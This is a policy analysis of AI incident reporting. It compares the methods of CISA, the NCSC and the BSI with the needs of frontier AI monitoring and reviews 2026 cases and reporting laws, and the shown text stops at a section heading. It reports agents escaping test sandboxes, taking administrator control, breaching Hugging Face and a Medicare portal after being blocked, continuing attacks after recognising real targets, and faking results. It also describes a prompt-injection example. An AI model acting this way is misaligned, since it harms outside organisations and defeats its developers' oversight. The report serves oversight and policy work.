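# What national cyber agencies' threat reporting methods could offer frontier AI risk monitoring

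## How cyber agencies report threats and what a frontier AI monitor has to track

National cyber security agencies are government bodies that help defend a country's computer systems. They collect reports of attacks, warn others who could be next, and publish assessments of where the threat is heading. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. It has no reporting system as old or as far-reaching. This became a practical problem in 2026, when several developers (the companies that train these models) disclosed that agents under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations. People then wanted to know who should have noticed, who should have been told, and how soon. Cyber agencies have worked on similar questions since the 1990s.

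### Three agencies and what they publish

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018, is part of the US Department of Homeland Security. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix security problems, but its role with state governments and the private companies that run power grids, hospitals and pipelines is mostly advisory. Its publications tend to focus on immediate threats. They include short alerts about a flaw or an attack campaign, longer technical advisories that tell defenders what traces to look for (often signed jointly with the FBI, the National Security Agency and foreign partners), and a public catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit. CISA also reviews its own work each year. Forward-looking assessments of the threat to the United States come mainly from the intelligence agencies.

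Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It opened in 2016, cannot issue fines, and advises everyone from households to government departments. It publishes advisories, analyses of malicious software and an annual review, and a team of its analysts writes assessments in the style of the intelligence services. One of these, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. The analysts combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, and aim to give policymakers independent judgements. A frontier AI monitor that wanted to produce similar assessments would have to identify its own equivalent of the classified material, which is most likely the developers' internal test records.

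Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, its German initials) was founded in 1991 and reports to the Federal Ministry of the Interior. It protects the federal government's own networks, supervises the security of critical infrastructure and other important firms, and advises the public. Operators it supervises must by law report serious incidents to it, so it is a regulator in a way the NCSC is not. It publishes warnings colour-coded by urgency, technical advisories through its emergency response team, and an annual report on the state of IT security in Germany.

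The three differ, but they do much the same work in much the same order. Suppose a water company finds an intruder in its network. Somebody must already have *defined* which events count, or the company will not know whether to report it. The agency *collects* the report. It *shares* a warning with other water companies without naming the victim, perhaps through an information sharing and analysis centre, a member body for one sector. If the intruder exploited a flaw in a commercial product, the agency or a partner *catalogues* the flaw under a standard identifier so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Staff *grade* the incident to decide how much help to give. Analysts *assess* what it means alongside other evidence, and state how likely their conclusions are and how good the evidence is. The agency *publishes* what it can. In the worst cases somebody *investigates* the causes at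 length, and the findings may change the definition of which events count.

Mistakes early in this chain do more damage than later ones. Analysts can redo a ranking distorted by a poor grading scale, but if the definition leaves out a class of event, they receive no reports of it to rank.

### What there is to track, and who can see it

A frontier AI monitor has to track three kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, agents acting outside their instructions, and dangerous capabilities that have not yet caused harm. These risks differ most in where evidence of them is found.

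Cyber agencies are used to dealing with deliberate misuse, which involves a human attacker and usually a victim, but the evidence is scattered. The developer of an online model can see the user's account and requests, the victim sees the intrusion, and a security firm that cleans up after many victims sees patterns across them. Google holds several of these positions at once. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, draws on the incident response work of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, on Google's own Gemini models and on its analysts' research. Governments rely on such firms. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, takes its examples from industry reporting, including one of a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in February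 2026. If an attacker downloads an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can copy, and runs it on private machines, no developer sees the activity.

An AI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks limits that its operator set. The developer usually holds nearly all the evidence, including the record of what the agent did, often its written reasoning, the instructions it had, and the design of the environment it ran in. Outside evaluators, whom developers hire to test models, hold some of this evidence, while a victim sees only the effects on itself. But developers may not have read everything they hold. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October 2026 that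 developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test because there is too much data for people to go through. A developer can therefore report honestly and still miss most of what happened.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents include more than break-ins, and the count gives little indication of how often they happen. Johnson writes that researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer of 2026, but there is no agreed figure.

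A model can have a dangerous capability before anyone has used it to cause harm, so there may be no incident to report. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, that it considered so good at hacking that it would release it only to a small group of trusted organisations. Nobody had been attacked with it, and the evidence came from capability evaluations, which are controlled tests of what a model can do. Developers, evaluators and government bodies all run these tests. The government bodies include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Fortune (2026) reported that in May the department signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their strongest models before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.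 The announcement later disappeared from the department's website. Cyber agencies can add knowledge of the adversaries who would want such a capability, which the testers lack. But experts consulted by GAO pointed out that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing how good a generative model is at attack or defence, so two testers' results may not be comparable.

A single event can belong to all three kinds, depending on the observer. The breach that brought the subject to public attention began as a capability measurement, became a control incident, and for some days looked to its victim like an attack by an unknown outsider.

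### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal research model. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and left off some of its product safeguards to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached the public internet on 8 July, looking for the answers to the test. They inferred that Hugging Face, an online host for AI models and datasets, might store the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of its production systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

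Hugging Face caught the intrusion through its own monitoring and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole campaign, that the logs held more than 17,000 recorded events, and that the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but could not tell whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. An alert drew OpenAI's staff to strange activity inside their own network only on 19 July. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July.

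In its announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally, which is true of the activity inside OpenAI's network. But Hugging Face had found, stopped and publicly disclosed the breach of its own systems before OpenAI knew of any connection, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm the link. If Hugging Face had not detected the breach, the event might have stayed an internal matter for much longer.

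OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent with internet access it should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They shut it down, made fixes and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the open internet a day later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. No outside party was known to have been harmed at the time of the June alert, and it is not obvious that any cyber reporting rule would have required the company to tell anyone.

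The extent of the damage took weeks to establish, and the victim count changed between 28 and 29 July. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Press reports named Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, as another victim. Hugging Face then corrected its own account, saying that the agents had entered an unsecured application run by a Modal customer and that Modal's own platform was intact (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

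People still disagree about how to describe the incident. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word "rogue" because the agent was cheating to complete a task it had been given. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers intended, and attributes it to a rare combination of circumstances. For a monitor, the breach is an AI control incident on either reading, because nobody told the agents to enter Hugging Face and they broke through the limits OpenAI had set. The explanation matters more for predicting the next incident than for classifying this one.

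Outsiders have checked part of the story. OpenAI's 37-page report came out on 26 August together with a 91-page independent analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote the analysis. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that they spent six days at OpenAI and that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the May warnings and the week in which OpenAI worked out its own involvement. The public therefore still relies mainly on OpenAI's account of how quickly it noticed the problem.

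### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports the results. Staff began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day they had identified three incidents, covering six runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The earliest dated from April. In the worst, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, the model put harmful software online for about an hour, and the software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to gain further access. In the third, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and entered one company's internet-facing application.

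Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

All three incidents happened in tests that Irregular, an outside company, ran for Anthropic. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. This is partly right, because the models had been told to attack and given a false description of their environment. But in all four runs of the worst incident, the model concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real and carried on anyway. The newest of the three models stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anyone who classified all three incidents by Anthropic's label would miss this difference.

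The same fault then turned up in a test of a Meta model. In early August Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story, gave two accounts of how serious this was. The news site The Information had reported that the model altered the victim's internal environment. Irregular replied that it was the same environment problem Anthropic had disclosed, with no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reported that Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular.

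Google was the last to confirm an incident, on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. The fictional target in the exercise shared its name with a real company. Gemini stopped once it had identified the targets as real, and Google says it contacted the companies affected. Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified the relevant developers in late July. Google could therefore have disclosed the incident publicly about seven weeks earlier than it did. Responsibility is still contested, and a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards.

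One evaluator was the common link between incidents at several competing developers, each of which could see only its own. Cyber agencies see the same pattern when an attack reaches many customers through one supplier, and connecting such cases is one of the better reasons to have a central agency. Here, the connection became known through company statements and the press.

CISA, the National Security Agency and CAISSI responded in October with voluntary guidance on securing test environments. In November, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus. Its co-chair George Whitesides cited the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases as reasons for founding it, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026).

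### The reporter is also the source

Cyber agencies mostly hear about outside attackers from the victims. A victim may be embarrassed, and may report late or play down the loss, but it did not commit the act and generally wants the attacker stopped. Hugging Face's disclosure fits this pattern.

In the other cases, Anthropic, Meta and Google, or the evaluator they had hired, gave the first account of what their models had done. The developer built the system that caused the harm, holds the logs, decides when to search them and how to describe the event, and could lose customers by describing it badly. Anthropic searched its logs early and published within a week, while Google confirmed its incidents after a newspaper had the story. No outsider could have predicted which of the two would be more forthcoming.

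Reports from victims cannot simply make up for this. The main cases at the four developers affected up to eight organisations, and Hugging Face is the only one in these accounts that detected the intrusion on its own. Even with good detection and full logs, it could not identify the developer. A system that relied on victims' reports would have received one report, about an unidentified attacker.

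Cyber agencies have some experience with reporters who are also the source of the problem, since software makers regularly disclose flaws in their own products. But anyone with a copy of a product can look for flaws in it, and independent researchers find many of them first. A test run inside a developer's network leaves nothing for these researchers to find unless it reaches someone else's computers and the owners are watching.

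## Deciding what has to be reported

Attackers probe large networks constantly, and no agency wants a report of every probe. Cyber laws therefore define an incident broadly but require companies to report only those that pass a test of seriousness. Anyone writing a reporting rule for frontier AI has to set a similar threshold, with much less experience of which small events turn out to matter.

### Where cyber law draws the line

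In the United States, the test comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. Congress left the details to CISA, which published a proposal in April 2024, and companies do not have to report under the act until a final rule takes effect. The proposal would make companies in critical sectors report any substantial incident, meaning one that causes a "substantial loss" of confidentiality, integrity or availability in their systems, seriously affects the safety of their operations, or disrupts their business. Unauthorised access to systems or "nonpublic information" would also count, whatever the size of the loss, if the intruder came in through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host or a supplier. Failed attempts would not count, since an incident must have "actually" put information or a system in jeopardy.

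The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to apply from October 2024, covers "significant" incidents. An incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe disruption of a company's services or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people or organisations. Because it includes incidents that are only capable of causing harm, NIS2 requires reports at an earlier stage than the American CIRCIA proposal. If a power company found an intruder who could shut down its switching systems but had not touched anything, NIS2 would require a report, while under the CIRCIA proposal the company could argue that it had lost nothing substantial. For cloud providers and some other digital firms, the European Commission has added numerical thresholds, such as a loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Companies may also voluntarily report near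 misses, which the directive defines as events that could have compromised data or services but did not.

Both laws require the organisation under attack to report, which doesn't help if it hasn't noticed the attack, as with the two organisations that Anthropic reached.

### Source and target

The US guidance of October 2026 covers the opposite situation, in which the organisation that should report is the one whose system did the damage. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISSI, calls such an event an "SI control incident". In these incidents, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the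 operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. By that definition, the takeover inside OpenAI's own network on 5 July was already a control incident.

The same guidance defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

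A footnote distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cyber incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face breach was a cyber incident for Hugging Face and a control incident at OpenAI, but many events are only one or the other. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine it should have left alone has caused a control incident, but perhaps not a cyber incident. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has caused only a cyber incident, because the model did nothing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, similarly lists attacks on AI systems separately from harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents.

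The definition also leaves out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. If hidden text on a web page tells any visiting agent to send its user's files to a certain address, and an agent obeys, the agencies treat that as an instructed action, because an adversary gave the instruction. They treat a model with a deliberate backdoor the same way. This follows from the distinction between source and target, since the AI system is the attacker's target and tool. The usual cyber response of blocking the route, looking for the attacker and warning others fits these cases well. Counting them would also distort the figure a monitor most wants, which is how often models do these things without being told to.

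The exclusion makes sense for analysis but is hard to apply to reporting. On the day of discovery, a developer may not know whether planted text caused the agent's behavior, and finding out can take much longer than a reporting deadline allows. If the duty to report depends on the cause, the developer can wait until it knows the cause. A monitor would do better to require a report based on what the agent did and determine the cause afterwards.

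The words "significant" and "uninstructed" in the definition will cause arguments. The agencies leave "significant" to be defined by severity scores, which they list as future work. In a press release, NSA (2026) explains it as actions "with real-world impacts", and a developer who relied on that wording could leave out much of what happens inside its own network. "Uninstructed" is harder to settle. In Irregular's tests the models had orders to attack, and Google's fictional target shared its name with a real company, so it is debatable whether anyone instructed Gemini to enter the real one. The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake, so human error does not exclude an event from the definition. But a developer could still argue that the agent only did as it was told.

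### What the AI laws count

The guidance is voluntary. California's SB 53 is not, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's client alert, gives 1 January 2026 as the date it took effect. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires them to report a "critical safety incident". The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, lists four kinds:

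- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this

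A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only one of the four kinds of incident, deception, therefore counts before harm occurs. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that these thresholds exclude some incidents, such as a cyber breach that does documented psychological harm to 10,000 users.

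The final text of New York's RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, uses California's definition, but the act does not apply until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier, broader version from the New York State Senate counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Agents that broke into real companies would have had a fair chance of qualifying under that version. The state adopted California's wording after the governor negotiated amendments with legislators.

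The EU has a law and a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists that duty as binding and in force. The survey, which excludes the United States and China, found no binding duty of this kind on developers outside the EU. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with the American ones.

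The general-purpose AI code of practice explains how developers who sign it will meet the duty. Its reporting schedule covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where an intruder or the model itself removes the weights. The code also defines near misses, but according to Schwab and colleagues, a near miss matters only if the developer has reason to think it has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. Even then, the AI Office would learn of it soonest through a revised safety document, and the developer alone decides whether a revision is required.

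### Three cases

Three invented cases show how far apart these definitions are.

In the *data case*, an agent gathering market information for a user finds a password in public code, logs in to another company's database without asking, and reads unpublished sales totals. It takes no personal data and changes nothing. In the *blocked escape*, an agent under test tries to break out of its sandbox, and a network filter stops it. In the *capability test*, a model does only what its evaluators ask and shows that it can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software.

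The last row of the table covers the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June.

| Definition and its status | Data case | Blocked escape | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA proposal (needs a final rule) | Only if the agent came in through a compromised cloud provider or supplier; the victim reports | No | No |
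| NIS2 (in force) | Only if the access could have led to severe disruption, loss or damage; the victim reports | Voluntary, as a near miss | No |
| US guidance of October 2026 (voluntary) | Yes, as a control incident | Yes, as a near miss | No |
| SB 53 (in force) and RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only if the model deceived its developer and showed a higher catastrophic risk | Same condition | No |
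| EU AI Act (in force) and code (voluntary) | Doubtful; a serious cybersecurity breach is the likeliest heading | No, though the developer may have to revise its safety documents | No, with the same proviso |
| House bill (in committee) | Yes | Yes, unless the test was designed to provoke escapes | Yes, if the capability could pose serious risks to national security or public safety |

The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, and a lawyer could contest several of them. The term "serious cybersecurity breach" has no threshold for deciding whether it covers the data case, and under the US guidance a blocked escape counts as a full control incident if the agent broke through an inner control before an outer one stopped it. Even so, the two laws that bind frontier developers today, SB 53 and the AI Act, do not reliably require reporting of any of the three cases.

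SB 53 also gives the state some capability findings through its risk summaries. Large developers have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, and about every three months they send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A dangerous capability would probably appear in one of these summaries, but the developer would choose the timing and wording.

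Another U.S. House of Representatives bill, *The FRONTIER Act*, keeps California's four kinds of incident but drops the requirement that access to weights or loss of control result in death or injury. That change would certainly make most of the summer's break-ins reportable, and probably the data case too. The bill would also displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about it on the forum LessWrong.

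### Narrow and broad triggers

Narrow triggers make reporting duties easier to follow and enforce. A developer can tell whether 50 people have died, but it can't easily tell whether its model has infringed an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues criticise that part of the AI Act because nobody has turned it into something a developer could look for in its own data. A regulator can also more easily punish a failure to report when both sides know what the duty was.

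Harm often occurs where the developer cannot see it. If a model helps someone with a weapon, the developer has a record of the conversation but may never learn what the person did next. A rule that required reports only of confirmed harm would therefore depend on information the developer often lacks. Gomez and colleagues instead propose a short list of events that always require escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that even a single case of smallpox must be reported.

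The researchers tested their own framework, which includes this list and a near-miss criterion, on ten documented incidents. The near-miss criterion caught an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, where the actual harm was low but the potential harm was severe. The framework also discarded an alleged ricin plot that they had included as a near miss, so a broad trigger can still miss alarming cases. Because the researchers chose the incidents themselves and tested the framework only on paper, the exercise can't show how many reports such a rule would generate in practice.

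The House bill goes further than the list. It would require developers of models that the Commerce Department designates to report, within seven days, attempts by a model to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or gain unauthorised access. It also covers theft of weights and three kinds of capability: hacking important systems, helping people to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and automating AI research without prompting. No other definition here treats a test result as reportable in itself. LegiScan's tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), shows the bill with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and lists no amendments.

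Unlike the US guidance, the bill's near-miss clause covers only cases where luck prevented the harm, such as when a user who got dangerous help lacked the skill to use it. Cases where the developer's safeguards prevented the harm don't count. This is a sensible distinction, but it doesn't apply to the blocked escape, because the bill lists attempts as reportable whether or not they succeed.

The bill exempts behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. Most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during hacking tests. These tests are meant to elicit attacks on their own targets, so an agent's move onto the open internet should still have to be reported. But the developer is the first to judge what a test was for and what the behaviour indicates.

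*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) would instead have developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, which is a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of the claims would be an incident. This would catch all three invented cases if the claims were specific. But a developer could write claims too vague for any event to weaken, so someone would have to review them before the first incident.

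Experience with near-miss triggers is limited. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses AI incident reporting partly on whether it explicitly covers near misses, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report an AI near miss in any of the twenty jurisdictions they reviewed. Only two instruments covered anticipated harm, the EU code and Korea's guidelines for the financial sector. The Korean guidelines ask companies to tell their supervisor at once if an AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk has occurred or may occur. Schwab and colleagues consider this stricter than the EU code on this point because the company doesn't first have to weigh how much the event matters. The company still has to decide whether an incident "may" occur, however, and the guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalty.

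India's general cyber rules of 2022 already require reports of targeted scanning of critical systems, which usually takes place before any attack. Newer guidelines list AI-assisted exploitation among the events subject to the same six-hour deadline. For AI incidents more widely, India plans a national database that would accept reports without the threat of a penalty, and Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had deliberately left out penalties. The Korean guidelines date from 2026 and the Indian database is not running, so neither country can show whether a broad trigger brings in useful reports or only a larger number of reports.

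### Too many reports

The usual objection to a broad trigger is that it would produce too many reports. If the summer's escapes ran to hundreds or thousands, a rule requiring a full report on every attempt, including blocked ones, could overwhelm a small agency. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar strain inside companies, where people have to check a growing number of automated alerts. Moran's office has already addressed this concern. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would set the thresholds with developers to avoid burdening them unnecessarily.

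A reporting duty that starts when a developer knows of an event gives developers a reason to monitor less. A company that read fewer of its logs would have fewer reports to file, and outsiders could not tell whether it had fewer events or had just missed more of them.

Some triggers would also be met all the time, which would make reports uninformative. Gomez and colleagues give the example of psychological harm from chatbots, which have so many users that a little harm is always occurring. They suggest triggering a report when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. The same could apply to escape attempts in testing, if models make them routinely.

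The volume objection is strong against requiring the same form by the same deadline for every event, but much weaker against collecting the information at all. Anthropic needed only about a day to find its three incidents in a very large set of test records. Blocked attempts would far outnumber successful break-ins, but a developer can count the blocked attempts and send the totals periodically. EU financial rules already require firms to group related incidents with the same root cause. Grouping the failures in Irregular's test environment in this way would have shown the connection between developers, which individual reports would not.

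Other industries have long used near-miss reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine safety-critical industries and treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices that a system can combine. For frontier AI, the most defensible combination is probably a short list of events that must be reported even if they cause no harm, a test of whether only luck prevented harm in a near miss, and periodic counts of the rest. Capabilities are harder to fit into this system because a test result doesn't occur at a specific moment, and developers may disagree about when a capability becomes dangerous.

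Even a good definition would not have been enough in July. If the House bill had been law and OpenAI had accepted that the bill's exemption for tests did not cover the takeover of 5 July, the company would have had until 12 July to report it. Its agents were already inside Hugging Face by then.

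## Getting reports in on time

An organisation may report late because it was slow to discover the event (detection delay) or slow to report the event after discovering it (notification delay). The legal time limit for a report, or reporting clock, normally starts at discovery or later, so it can shorten only the notification delay.

### How the cyber clocks run

NIS2 has the more detailed schedule. A company that becomes aware of a significant incident has 24 hours to send an early warning to its national authority or response team, which in Germany means the BSI. The warning can be very short, but it has to indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the company sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and any technical traces that would help others recognise the attack.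 A final report on the likely cause and the remedies is due a month after that. If the incident is still going on, the company sends a progress report instead, and the final report follows once it has dealt with the incident.

The authority, in turn, should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on what to do.

CIRCIA would require companies in critical sectors to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. They would also have to send a supplement when they learn something substantially new. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was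 still pending on 10 November. Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Deadlines triggered by "becoming aware" or "reasonably believing" start before an organization is certain. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's deadline starts later, giving listed companies four business days to disclose an incident after they determine that it is material, meaning important to investors. They must make that determination without unreasonable delay, but a company that needs three weeks to decide can still disclose on time.

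The two laws also differ in how they treat companies that don't report. Under NIS2, national authorities can fine the most important companies up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. CIRCIA relies instead on demands for information. CISA can ask a company about a suspected incident, then subpoena it, and then have the Justice Department take the matter to court.

### The clocks for frontier AI

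Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours. According to the governor's office, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, which seems closer to the securities rule than to NIS2.

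The EU code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Developers who sign it have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A death probably gets more time than a breach because a developer needs longer to connect a death with its model, while a breach can spread in the meantime.

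The code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI announced its models' role in the Hugging Face breach one day after finding the stolen credentials. Counting from that discovery, it would have met all of them, although its agents had first gained access ten days before the announcement.

Outsiders cannot easily find out what developers have filed under these rules. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and its first annual summary, which will be anonymised and aggregated, is due in 2027. New York's reporting duty has not begun, and reports under the EU code go to the AI Office, not to the public. Companies tell an agency more when it will not publish what they say, but the secrecy means nobody outside can yet tell whether a quiet year in California reflects few incidents or a failure to report them.

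### The Medicare portal

An Australian case has unusually exact dates for both kinds of delay. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) of 24 September, OpenAI's research team used an internal model in June to study public spending on medicines. The agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other routes, and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, found that the agent had read non-public files and written files to the server. The government believes that the agent took no personal information.

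Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The access took place early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.

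In Australian dates, the email came 83 days after the access. (Some accounts give 84 because they combine the American date of the access with the Australian date of the email.) The detection delay was about 54 days and the notification delay about 29. If OpenAI's staff knew of the incident some days before they wrote it up, the detection delay was a little shorter and the notification delay a little longer.

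The table applies the AI reporting deadlines to these dates, on the assumption that each rule covered the event and that each clock would have started on 12 August. The first assumption is doubtful for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because their definitions are narrow.

| Rule | Time allowed for first report | Deadline | Days saved | Days still lost after the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | 57 |
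| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 24 | 59 |
| House bill | 7 days | 19 August | 22 | 61 |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 14 | 69 |

Even under the strictest deadline in the table, the Australian government would have remained uninformed for eight weeks. With a 24-hour deadline like that of NIS2, it would have found out only two days sooner than with the 72-hour one. Debating whether developers should have one day or three to report achieves little while detection takes nearly two months.

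The 26 days would still have been useful, because Services Australia began checking and securing the portal only after the email arrived. If the agent had found a real weakness, others could have used it during the month when OpenAI knew and the agency did not.

### Who receives the report

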